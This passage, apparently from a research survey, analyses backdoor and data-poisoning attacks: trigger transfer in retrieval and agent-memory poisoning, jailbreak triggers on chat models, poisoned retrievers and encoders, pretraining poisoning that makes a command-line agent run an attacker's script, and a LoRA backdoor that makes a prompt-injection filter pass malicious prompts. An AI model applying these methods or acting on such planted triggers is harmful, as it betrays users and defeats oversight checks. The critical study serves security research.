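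Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification*, call testing on classes absent from training the "all-to-unknown" setting. Their attack, DT-IBA, is a model-training attack that works by poisoning data. One network turns a reference photograph of the target person into a 128-bit code, and another hides that code in a different person's photograph as a faint change to the pixels. The attacker labels these photographs with the target's identity in the training data, so the victim system learns to treat the hidden code as a sign of who is in the picture. To impersonate someone new, the attacker needs only a reference photograph of that person from which to make a new code. DT-IBA therefore uses a rule to make a separate trigger for each target. A later attack on the same kind of system, *DiffPhysBA* (2024), uses a physical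 object as the trigger and aims to make the system identify anyone carrying it as one target person.

Sun and colleagues tested seven victim models on two datasets. Market-1501 has 751 people for training and 750 others for testing, and DukeMTMC-reID has 702 for training and 702 others for testing. They poisoned about 37.5% of the training images, far more than most poisoning attacks need. An attack counted as successful if the system's ten best matches included at least one photograph of the target person, which is a more lenient test than requiring a classifier's single answer to be the target. The attack success rate was 92% to 99.9% on Market-1501 and 80% to 93% on DukeMTMC-reID.

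To check that the code mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced it with random noise. The ASR fell to 1.3% with 39% of the images poisoned, which fits their explanation that the code carries the target's identity. With 49% poisoned, however, the ASR was 29.6%. This is harder to explain, and they don't discuss why noise should work so often.

It is also unclear whether the system has to match the query to a clean photograph or to one that also carries the trigger. In the formal definition of the attack, the query and the gallery photograph carry the same trigger. The procedure for calculating the ASR checks only whose photograph the system returned and does not specify whether the gallery photographs were clean. If they carried the trigger too, the attacker would need access to the stored photographs as well as the query. The system might then be matching one hidden code with another, without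 connecting either to the target's appearance.

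## When does a learned trigger work on new queries and new models?

Papers on learned triggers often report that an attack "transfers", but the word covers three kinds of result. A trigger may work on new queries from the same source as those used to learn it. It may work in a new domain, as when an attacker learns it from personal chats and uses it against a medical assistant. Or it may work on a new model, such as an encoder the attacker didn't have. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. Chaudhari and colleagues found that Phantom documents reached the top five results every time when moved to a different collection of questions, but 16% of the time when moved to a closely related retriever.

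### New queries from the same source

New queries from the same source are the easiest case, partly because a text trigger is short and has little room to overfit. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the trigger has $k$, there are only $V^k$ possible triggers. A standard result in learning theory then limits the gap between a trigger's success rate on $N$ randomly drawn queries and its success rate on all queries from that source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every possible trigger is at most

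$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln V+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a six-token trigger, a vocabulary of 30,000 and 1,000 queries, the gap is at most 18 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a 20-token trigger and 25 queries, the formula gives more than 100 points, which is too large to be a useful limit. Actual gaps are usually much smaller, because the formula allows for the worst possible trigger. It applies only when the new queries come from the same source as those used to learn the trigger, so it doesn't cover new domains.

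Chen and colleagues built AgentPoison's poisoned records from training data, separate from the test queries, but they say only that they optimised the trigger on a sample of ordinary queries. Those queries probably came from the training data too, in which case the average retrieval success of 81% was measured on new queries. Even if some came from the test set, fitting a trigger of two to six tokens to them could not have raised the success rate much.

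Phantom's test was slightly harder because the search added the phrase to the end of unrelated queries, while the test questions used it naturally. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the test for three phrases with 75 questions each instead of 25. The retriever missed the document for 5.6% to 12% of them, compared with 2.7% to 10.7% before, so the first result wasn't due to a lucky choice of questions.

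For triggers that act on a language model directly, the best evidence comes from Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used GCG to learn 20-token triggers on 25 instructions that chat models should refuse, then tested the triggers on 25 others from the same collection. They measured the rise in ASR that the trigger caused:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\big).$$

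Subtracting the rate without the trigger matters because some models comply with some of these instructions anyway. On four models that had been taught to refuse by fine-tuning on example answers, compliance rose more for the new instructions than for those used in the search. All four models were tested on the same two groups of 25 instructions, so the new group may have been easier. Still, there is no sign of overfitting, even though the formula above gives no guarantee for a search this small. The finding applies only to triggers that worked on the original instructions.

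### New domains

Meade and colleagues also tried the same triggers on four other collections of instructions, 418 in total, on subjects including controversial topics and hate speech. The triggers worked about equally well on three collections and clearly less well on the fourth, though they still had some effect. All the instructions were of similar length, so the triggers might do worse on longer ones.

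For retrieval, *MemPoison* provides the most direct test. Wang and colleagues learned a trigger only from LongMemEval, a dataset of long conversations with a personal assistant, then used it against all three of their agents. Only the personal agent was built on that dataset. The table shows how often the poisoned record was the top result for a triggered question when the memory stored records unchanged.

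| How the poisoned record contains the trigger | Personal | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one statement with the harmful content | 100% | 94% | 92% |
| Simply placed next to the harmful content | 97% | 50% | 67% |

The first row is strong evidence that a trigger can carry over to new domains. The search used ordinary personal conversations and no medical or financial text. It moved triggered texts away from those conversations, and they also ended up far enough from medical and financial records for retrieval to work.

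Both rows use the same trigger, so the trigger alone can't explain the result in the first. During the search, Wang and colleagues always joined the trigger to the surrounding text in a single statement, so a record without that statement differs from the texts used in the search. Omitting it made little difference on the personal agent, but lowered the score by 44 points on the medical agent and 25 on the financial one. An attack apparently works better when only the wording or the domain is new than when both are.

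The trigger also worked with a larger memory. As the number of ordinary records rose from 1,000 to 7,000, a single poisoned record was still the top result for more than 95% of triggered questions. By contrast, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that adding texts with correct answers sharply reduced AgentPoison's success. The two results are compatible because the added texts answered the test questions directly, so they competed with the poisoned texts much more strongly than other ordinary records would.

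Phantom's result on a new question collection was even better than MemPoison's. Chaudhari and colleagues optimised a document with queries from MS MARCO and tested it on Natural Questions, where the retriever returned it in the top five for every triggered question. However, they describe this test as using a single document, and in Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark the retriever never returned Phantom's document. Both collections consist of general questions people asked a search engine, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from personal chats to financial reports. BadCLIP was tested on a wider range of subjects, with near-perfect ASR on ten datasets after training on ImageNet, but it relies on a trained generator.

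### New retrievers

Results on new retrievers are much less consistent. Chen and colleagues learned AgentPoison triggers on each of five encoders, then tested each trigger on the other four and on an OpenAI encoder that they could use only through its public interface. They report that the triggers generally transferred well on all three agents. Triggers transferred better between encoders trained in similar ways, such as two trained to tell matching texts from non-matching ones.

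Transfer may have been easier in the driving test because Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on the same published driving data. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder is unlikely to have a surrogate trained on the same data. The researchers trained these encoders themselves because driving records consist largely of numbers. For the other two agents, they used encoders that other developers had trained and released, and they report a similar pattern.

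Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with eight encoders and a MemPoison trigger. Retrieval success was high for many encoder pairs, but transfer was weaker when the victim used aMPNet. Accuracy on ordinary questions depended almost entirely on the victim's encoder rather than the one used to learn the trigger. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, where they expect transfer might be worse.

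Phantom did far worse on new retrievers. Chaudhari and colleagues optimised a document for Contriever and tested it on three others. DPR and ANCE never returned it in the top five, while Contriever-MS, which is Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, did so 16% of the time. Contriever-MS isn't especially hard to attack, since documents optimised for it directly reached the top five about 68% of the time, averaged over three phrases.

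The difference probably arises because, in AgentPoison and MemPoison, the query and the stored text both contain the trigger. If the victim switches to another encoder, the shared words still make the two embeddings similar. Phantom's query and document share no such optimised string. Its search chose the document's words because one encoder placed them near queries containing the phrase, and another encoder may place them elsewhere.

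If that is right, some of AgentPoison's transfer would occur without any optimisation. BadChain's trigger phrase wasn't optimised for retrieval, yet the driving agent retrieved only poisoned records for 36% to 43% of queries containing it. Transfer tests should therefore compare the transferred trigger with an unoptimised one on the same encoder, and attribute only the difference to optimisation. Neither study describes such a comparison for its transfer tests.

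*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on systems that answer text questions by retrieving pictures with captions. The attacks have no trigger, but they show which kinds of optimised content still work on a new encoder. The local attack adds a false but relevant picture for one question, then alters its pixels to bring its embedding closer to the question's. The global attack starts from random noise and optimises one picture to match every question. The attackers made the pictures with CLIP and tested them on OpenCLIP and SigLIP, two encoders of the same general kind.

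The local attack still worked well, reducing retrieval of the correct pictures by up to 56%. The global attack transferred less well because the embeddings of its pictures shifted substantially between encoders. Ha and colleagues found that local pictures without the pixel changes also reduced retrieval of the correct pictures, by up to 45.6% on OpenCLIP. The two figures may come from different test settings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the local attack's success comes from showing a relevant picture, which any good encoder would recognise. The global picture has no relevant content, so its success depends on the optimisation, much as Phantom's does.

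### Several unknown parts at once

A real attacker may not know which retriever, memory system or language model the victim uses. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PipePoison, an attack for this case. PipePoison uses no trigger. It optimises the text an agent will store and targets questions on an expected subject. The attacker builds several local systems with different components and optimises one text against all of them, giving more weight to whichever stage (storing, retrieving or using the text) is currently failing.

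When the attacker's local system matched the victim's, PipePoison changed the agent's behaviour 19.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier attack, averaged over 12 combinations of agent and memory system. On victims with an entirely new configuration, its lead was 16 points. Optimising against varied systems therefore seems to help. However, these figures don't show how much success PipePoison lost on unfamiliar systems, because its lead could stay nearly the same even if both attacks became much weaker.

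Zang and colleagues also show that the memory system affects retrieval, even when the retriever is the same. They tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Later questions retrieved the attack text 93.1% of the time when they put it directly into memory, but 77.9% of the time when the memory system processed it first. The system often removed or changed the words that made the text match later questions.

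Chaudhari and colleagues tested new queries and an unknown retriever together in ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about a user's own files. NVIDIA hadn't disclosed which retriever the program used. The researchers made a document using Contriever and MS MARCO queries, then added it to ChatRTX's default collection of articles about games. The program returned the document as its top result and followed the instruction in it. A second document also worked in a collection of about 50,000 emails. The tests covered only a few questions and gave no success rate, and the games collection was small, so few articles could outrank the document. The tests show that a trigger can work on an unknown retriever, despite the failures on DPR and ANCE, but not how often it does.

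### New language models

Changing the language model matters less when the attack depends mainly on retrieval. Wang and colleagues kept the retriever and memory system the same and ran the agent on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The poisoned record was the top result for 91% to 98% of triggered questions, and the agent followed it 82% to 95% of the time.

The results varied much more in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which the language model also selects what to store in memory. The attack always succeeded with three models, but it succeeded only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the poisoned statement in 20% of attempts. When a separate memory system handled storage, the same model had followed the poisoned record 88% of the time. How well an attack carries over to a new model therefore depends on what the model does in the system.

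Text optimised to influence one language model transfers poorly to others. Chaudhari and colleagues tested Phantom's optional second string, which makes a model more likely to obey the document's instruction. They optimised the string on one model and tried it on others. The table shows how often the system gave a hostile opinion about the named company or person, averaged over three phrases.

| Language model under attack | Instruction alone | With string optimised on this model | With string optimised on another model |
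|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 86.2% | 32.9% (from Gemma-7B) |
| Gemma-7B | 44.0% | 83.1% | 40.0% (from Vicuna-7B) |
| Gemma-2B | 86.2% | Not needed | 60.0% (from Vicuna-7B), 68.0% (from Gemma-7B) |
| Llama3-8B | 89.8% | Not needed | 90.2% (from either) |

Chaudhari and colleagues present the last column as evidence that the attack can affect several kinds of model. But compared with the first column, adding the transferred string made the attack less successful on three of the four models and made no difference on the fourth. The instruction worked on the new models, but the optimised string didn't help. With 25 questions per phrase and three runs, the small difference on Gemma-7B could be chance, but the differences on Vicuna-7B and Gemma-2B are too large to dismiss easily as chance.

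Meade and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from tests on 13 open models. Triggers learned on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of chat models from 2023, also worked on some other models, but on average they didn't raise the ASR on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B. The developers of these three had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Triggers didn't even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

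This last failure has two possible causes. Triggers learned directly on the 13-billion-parameter version raised its ASR by an average of only four points, so there was little success to transfer. Meade and colleagues also stopped each search after 24 hours, before some had succeeded, so a longer search might give a different result. They reproduced an earlier finding that such triggers transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

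### Compact clusters

Chen and colleagues attribute AgentPoison's transfer to the clustering of triggered queries, and Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for MemPoison. MemPoison provides reasonable evidence for this explanation in new domains by reporting each agent's retrieval results with each clustering term removed. These tests used a memory system that rewrites its entries.

| Version of MemPoison | Personal | Medical | Financial |
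|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| Without the term that keeps triggered texts close together | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Without the term that keeps them away from ordinary texts | 78% | 63% | 33% |

Both terms matter more in the new domains than in the domain where the trigger was learned. Without the first term, the attack kept more than half of its retrieval success on the personal agent, but only about a third on the medical agent and a quarter on the financial one. The memory still stored the trigger and the harmful content in over 90% of attempts, so the losses came mainly from retrieval. Medical and financial questions may also be harder for a weak trigger for reasons other than being new. Learning a second trigger on financial data would help to check this.

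Wang and colleagues also looked at how the trigger creates the cluster. In the last layer of the encoder MiniLM, adding the trigger to a query shifted attention (the weight the network gives each token when it combines them) from the query's main words to the trigger. This would make the rest of the query matter less. They show this for only one query and caution that one layer can't fully describe what the network does.

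The clustering explanation is still a conjecture for new encoders. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer they observed to the term that keeps triggered texts together, but they report results without that term only for the three agents, not for the pairs of encoders. The words shared by the query and the record could therefore explain the transfer just as well.

### Anisotropy

Some encoders place nearly all texts in a narrow region of the embedding space, so that even unrelated texts have similar embeddings. This property is called anisotropy. A simple measure is the average similarity of two texts $x$ and $x'$ chosen at random:

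$$A(E)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\cos\big(E(x),E(x')\big)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between texts in 5,000 random pairs from LongMemEval under different encoders. Similarity was high for ANCE, E5 and Arctic, and low for MiniLM and aMPNet. High similarity between random texts indicates anisotropy, and more anisotropic encoders tended to be easier targets for a transferred trigger, which fits the weak results on aMPNet. This trend doesn't show that anisotropy causes the vulnerability, because only a handful of encoders were compared and they also differ in size, design and training data.

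Crowding alone can't explain it either. Suppose every embedding combines a direction $u$ common to all texts with a direction $z_x$ specific to the text, at right angles to $u$:

$$E(x)=\sqrt{a}\,u+\sqrt{1-a}\,z_x,$$

where all the vectors have length 1 and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The similarity between a query $q$ and a document $d$ is then

$$\cos\big(E(q),E(d)\big)=a+(1-a)\cos(z_q,z_d).$$

A larger $a$ makes the space more crowded and raises the average similarity, but it doesn't change the documents' ranking. A retriever that returns the best matches would return the same ones, so the poisoned record would be no more likely to be retrieved.

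Something less uniform must be involved. Wang and colleagues suggest "hubness", in which a few texts lie unusually close to many others and so appear in many search results. Hubness could affect the order of results, but they report a trend with anisotropy, so hubness remains a conjecture. The trend doesn't hold for every attack, since Phantom's document never transferred to ANCE, one of the most anisotropic encoders in the comparison. Perhaps anisotropy helps only attacks in which the query and the record share a trigger.

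### Similar training data

Chen and colleagues suggest that a region of the embedding space that is empty for one encoder will probably be empty for another trained on similar data, but they did not test this. The better transfer they saw was between encoders with similar training methods, and those encoders may have other things in common. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train several encoders with the same method on different data and compare transfer between them.

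The available evidence suggests that similar training isn't enough for a trigger to work on a new model. Contriever-MS started from Contriever's weights and was trained further on one set of questions, which was enough to stop Phantom's document from working on both models most of the time. Similar training may still help attacks like AgentPoison, which need only a large empty region, more than attacks like Phantom, which need one document to land in a particular place.

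### Separability

The flat boundary that Phantom needs between queries with the phrase and queries without it comes from a more exact condition. Let $D_t$ be a set of queries with the phrase and $D_c$ a set without it. Let $s(q)$ be the similarity of the last document that makes it into the results for query $q$. The attack can work on all these queries only if some document embedding $v$ satisfies

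$$E(q)\cdot v>s(q)\;\text{ for every } q\in D_t,\qquad E(q)\cdot v<s(q)\;\text{ for every } q\in D_c.$$

When $s(q)$ is roughly the same for all queries, this reduces to the flat boundary. For each of 198 phrases, Chaudhari and colleagues fitted such a boundary between 50 queries with the phrase and 50 without it. The boundary separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly all of the phrases, including the many for which the attack failed. This is expected because Contriever's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 50 points.

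Chaudhari and colleagues therefore used the distance between the two groups' average embeddings instead, which was most informative when it was very large or very small. Separability is the only one of the four explanations that researchers have checked against the success or failure of a large number of separate attacks. It predicts success on new queries to the retriever that produced the embeddings, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not check whether phrases with a large distance also transfer better to other retrievers. A large distance shows only that one encoder reacts strongly to the phrase, and a document optimised for that encoder could still end up in the wrong part of another encoder's embedding space.

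## How do attacks that train the model work?

An attacker who trains the model can choose almost any trigger. The hard part is training the model to respond to the trigger without degrading its performance on ordinary inputs, and making that response survive any later training by the model's owner.

### Mixing clean and triggered examples

The basic method comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper first describes a hypothetical backdoor made of three networks. One reads a handwritten digit, a second checks for a trigger, and a third passes on the first network's answer unless the second has found the trigger. A customer who had ordered a network of a particular design would notice the extra parts, so the attacker needs weights that make that design both read digits and respond to the trigger.

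To find such weights, Gu and colleagues copied a share $p$ of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the attacker's label, and trained the network on everything. With $n$ original images there are $pn$ copies, so the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{1+p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big]+p\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_w(x\oplus t),y^*)\big]\Big).$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the model-training objective from the first section, with $\lambda=p$. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, because any mistake on an unmarked image raises it. The second term creates the backdoor, because the data also contains each copy's unmarked original with its true label, so only the trigger can account for the copy's different label.

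The two terms conflict little if the trigger never occurs by chance. Gu and colleagues put their trigger in a corner that was dark in every ordinary image. The attack worked even when $p$ was 10%, which gives triggered images a tenth of the weight of clean ones. A larger $p$ made the backdoor more reliable but also increased errors on clean images.

They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. At most 0.09% of triggered images were not given the attacker's label, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When they trained a network to read every triggered digit as the next one up, some of its first-layer filters seemed to be dedicated to detecting the trigger, much like the separate detector in the thought experiment.

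The triggers for a detector of American traffic signs were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The altered detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% before the attack, and it became 89.3% with the square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower.

Gu and colleagues then tested what happens when a user downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, and trained the final layers from scratch on clean pictures. The trigger lowered the new network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a fall from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network that had never had a backdoor. The neurons that detected the trigger still fired, but the new final layers had not been trained to connect them with a particular label, so the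 attacker could still cause mistakes but could no longer choose which wrong label the network gave.

### An image encoder

Many developers now build classifiers by downloading an encoder and training a small network on top. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) found a way for an attacker to choose the label that a classifier built later on the encoder will give to triggered pictures. The attacker takes one photograph of the target class, called the reference image, and trains the encoder to give every triggered picture nearly the same embedding as the reference image. A classifier that labels the reference image a truck should then label every triggered picture a truck.

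Let $f$ be the original encoder, $f'$ the altered one, $r$ the reference image and $s$ a similarity score. For one trigger and one reference image, the losses are

$$L_0=-\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f'(x\oplus t),f'(r))\big],\quad L_1=-s(f'(r),f(r)),\quad L_2=-\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(f'(x),f(x))\big],$$

and the attacker minimises $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$ over the weights of $f'$. The first loss creates the backdoor by pulling triggered pictures towards the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the original encoder put it, so that it still looks like a truck to a later classifier. The third does the same for ordinary pictures and so preserves clean accuracy. None of them needs labels, so the attacker can use any large set of pictures.

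Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a victim classifier for STL10, a similar dataset.

| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ (triggered pictures) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ (reference image) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ (ordinary pictures) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The result in the last row is the least obvious, since $L_2$ is there only to protect ordinary users. Without it, the later classifier becomes so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference image, and the triggered pictures get the same wrong label.

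The choice of photograph matters for the same reason. Three pictures of trucks, each used alone as the reference image, gave ASRs of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the victim's classifier labelled only the first as a truck. Using all three together gave an ASR of 99.24%. The trigger, by contrast, could be a plain white square. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker could optimise the trigger along with the encoder, but they saw no need to.

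The victim's classifier has one output for each class in its own training data, so it must give a picture from an unseen class, such as a teapot, one of the labels it already has. The trigger might still make it choose "truck", but "teapot" isn't an available label, so the class-disjoint test from the BadCLIP experiments would mean little.

This limit comes from the classifier and doesn't apply to the altered encoder. Jia and colleagues also attacked CLIP's image encoder, left its text encoder unchanged, and classified pictures by comparing them with captions. The ASR was above 99.8% on everyday objects, traffic signs and house numbers, although the attacker's pictures came from CIFAR-10, which contains no signs or digits. The house-number result is weak evidence, because unaltered CLIP already gave the target label to 54% of the marked pictures. Bai and colleagues' attack also worked on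 unseen classes, but they kept both of CLIP's encoders frozen.

### A retriever

A retriever has no classes, so the attacker ties the trigger to a document. Developers usually train retrievers with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for scoring the right document $d$ above the others in a batch $B$:

$$\ell(q,d)=-\log\frac{\exp(s(q,d)/\tau)}{\sum_{d'\in B}\exp(s(q,d')/\tau)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The usual combination of clean and triggered terms then becomes

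$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,d)}\big[\ell(q,d)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(q\oplus t,d^*)\big],$$

where $d^*$ is the attacker's document. The first term keeps ordinary search working, and the second brings triggered queries to $d^*$. Unlike in AgentPoison, the training itself moves the embeddings, so the words of the trigger hardly matter.

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains a retriever in this way and leaves the language model frozen. The attacker publishes the retriever together with a knowledge base that has some extra passages added. Another language model writes those passages to suit each question and support a false answer. Backdoors planted together can interfere with each other, so the attacker assigns each trigger its own type of question and a single answer for that type. For example, every triggered "who" question might lead to the same name.

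Cheng and colleagues tested four language models on four sets of questions. With rare strings as triggers, the system gave the attacker's exact answer 64% to 90% of the time. Without the attack, the rate was 1% to 10%, with one exception. ChatGLM's rate on Natural Questions was already 57%, so the attack explains only part of the 83.5% it reached there. Common phrases that a user might type by chance also worked as triggers, with rates of 61% to 90% on Vicuna.

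The attacker in TrojanRAG has to control the training. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Whispers in Grammars* that poisoning the training data can be enough. They put grammatical mistakes into some training questions and into the correct passages for those questions. Every question was still paired with its true answer, so anyone checking the pairings would find nothing wrong. During training, the contrastive loss pulled each faulty question towards its faulty passage, which taught the retriever to treat mistakes in both as a sign that they belong together.

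The attacker then adds unrelated passages with similar mistakes to the collection, and a user who makes a mistake in a question may get one of them. Long and colleagues report a high success rate when these passages made up 0.048% of the collection, or about 10,000 of its 21 million passages. By comparison, AgentPoison planted 2 to 20 records. Long and colleagues also found that training the retriever against wrong passages that look relevant, a standard way to improve retrievers, made the backdoor stronger.

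Both of these attacks add documents to the collection. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), Xu, Hua and Xiao showed that a malicious retriever can do harm even when the attacker can't change the collection. They attacked a search agent, a language model that searches several times and bases each new query on what it has found. The attacker can't foresee these queries, but in this system the retriever also receives the user's original question each time, so a trigger in that question is present in every search.

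Xu and colleagues trained retrievers to carry out three attacks. One hides useful evidence by learning to prefer passages that the original retriever ranked lowest. Another keeps returning one existing document chosen by the attacker. A third favours passages that tend to keep the agent searching, which runs up costs. As above, each attack adds a term to the ordinary retrieval loss, but here that term is summed over the successive rounds of a search.

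The version that hides evidence used 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer. On questions without the trigger, the backdoor changed F1 by less than two points in either direction. The trigger lowered F1 by 19 to 31 points across two retrievers, two question sets and three triggers. On HotpotQA, for example, one retriever's score was about 54 to 56 without the trigger and 25 to 26 with it.

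### A language model that acts as an agent

Language models are first trained on web text, which outsiders can contribute to. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning that text alone could plant a backdoor in an agent. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

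One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own request might supply. The poison also came in two forms. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which the trigger led to the harmful command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact.

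The table shows the results after all training when declarations made up 0.1% of the text. An attack counted as successful on a request if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts suits an attacker who needs to get through only once, but it gives much higher figures than a single attempt would. If every request had the same chance $a$ of success per attempt, the measure would equal

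$$1-(1-a)^{32},$$

and 92.7% would correspond to an $a$ of only about 8%. The true average can't be lower than that, though it could be much higher if the agent reliably obeys on some requests and never on others.

Most of the backdoor survived the later training. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With the rare string, the rates after the same three stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Demonstrations led to much lower final rates, 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of reply more easily than they do a belief about what a situation requires. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

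Unpoisoned models never issued the command. Poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of command-line requests, and issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed. Poisoning did not affect general ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

The 92% success rate and the 0.0005% poisoning rate come from different triggers, although the abstract gives them in the same sentence. Hu and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only with the rare string, in single runs of the largest model. Success was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, which an outsider could plausibly publish, while the rate behind the 92% figure corresponds to about half a million.

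### Variants of the trigger and new queries

A trained backdoor can generalise in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may work when the exact trigger appears in a new query, and it may work when something similar to the trigger appears instead. Let $Q$ be a set of queries absent from training and $V$ a set of variants of the trigger $t$. The two rates are

$$G_{\text{query}}=\Pr_{q\in Q}\big[f_w(q\oplus t)=y^*\big],\qquad G_{\text{variant}}=\Pr_{q\in Q,\;t'\in V}\big[f_w(q\oplus t')=y^*\big].$$

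A test on unseen classes makes $Q$ as different from the training data as possible. It measures the first but gives no information about the second.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured both on the same models. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the underlying language model stays frozen, and users download such adapters from public sites. Lelle's adapters turned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a system. The trigger, a citation of a section in one numbered internet standard, was meant to make the filter label a malicious prompt harmless.

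The original training set had 546 examples. Adding 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect. Adding 20 raised the average attack success rate to 73%, and adding 25 raised it to 100%, while clean accuracy stayed near 95%. The test prompts were new, so with 25 poisoned examples the backdoor generalised fully to queries of this kind.

Lelle expected it to generalise over citations too, because a rule such as "any technical authority with a section number" seemed easier for a small adapter to store than one exact string. The May 2026 results contradict that expectation.

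| Text placed before the malicious prompt | 20 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| Other standards in the same series, with a section | 26% | 96% |
| Standards in the same series, without a section | 20% | 90% |
| Other bodies' standards, with a section | 4% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 5% |

The adapter had learned to respond to the abbreviation that names the series, whatever number followed it. Citations of the same form from other standards bodies had little effect. The figures for 20 examples come from a single adapter, but they suggest that the response starts close to the exact string and spreads to related strings as the number of poisoned examples increases.

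It seems hard to predict which part of the trigger a model will learn to respond to. An adapter for Llama 3.2 responded to the common word at the start of the citation and ignored the rarer abbreviation. With a different trigger made of everyday words, Qwen learned to respond to a combination of several words, and no other kind of text in the test activated the backdoor.

The file-path trigger in the pretraining study worked on 92.0% of requests with paths absent from the poison and 92.2% with paths that were in it. But all those paths contained the same company name, just as all the citations that worked for Lelle contained the same abbreviation, so both models may have learned a shared word rather than a broader pattern. Hu and colleagues trained on many paths and wanted the model to respond to all paths of that kind, while Lelle trained on a single string and found out afterwards which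 variants worked. The requests in the pretraining study were also new, so it tested new queries and new variants of the trigger together.

A trigger that works in many variants isn't always better for the attacker, because people are more likely to discover it by accident, as with AnyDoor's trigger word. A trigger also doesn't need to work in many variants to work on new queries. The BadNets square worked on new queries but mostly failed when Li, Zhai and colleagues shifted it slightly.

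Language models add another kind of variation, because users can phrase the same task in many ways. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, fine-tuned older models to misclassify text that contained a chosen word. If $w_0$ stands for the original weights, their loss was

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\|w-w_0\|_2,$$

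where the average runs over clean and triggered examples together. The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, to preserve everything else the model can do. Kandpal and colleagues trained with one prompt format and tested 12 others. On GPT-J, the largest model at 6 billion parameters, the ASR was above 90% with all 12. The backdoor also tended to work best with the prompts that gave the highest clean accuracy, so a user who looked for a good prompt would probably strengthen it by accident.

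### What later training does to a backdoor

Kandpal and colleagues could remove their backdoors with about 500 steps of further training on ordinary text, however long the attacker had trained. The original training took about 400,000 steps. But in the pretraining study of 2026, the backdoor survived three stages of clean training. The models, the poison and the later training all differed, so we can't attribute the different outcomes to any one of them. The gap between declarations and demonstrations does show that the form of the poison matters, since all those models went through the same later stages.

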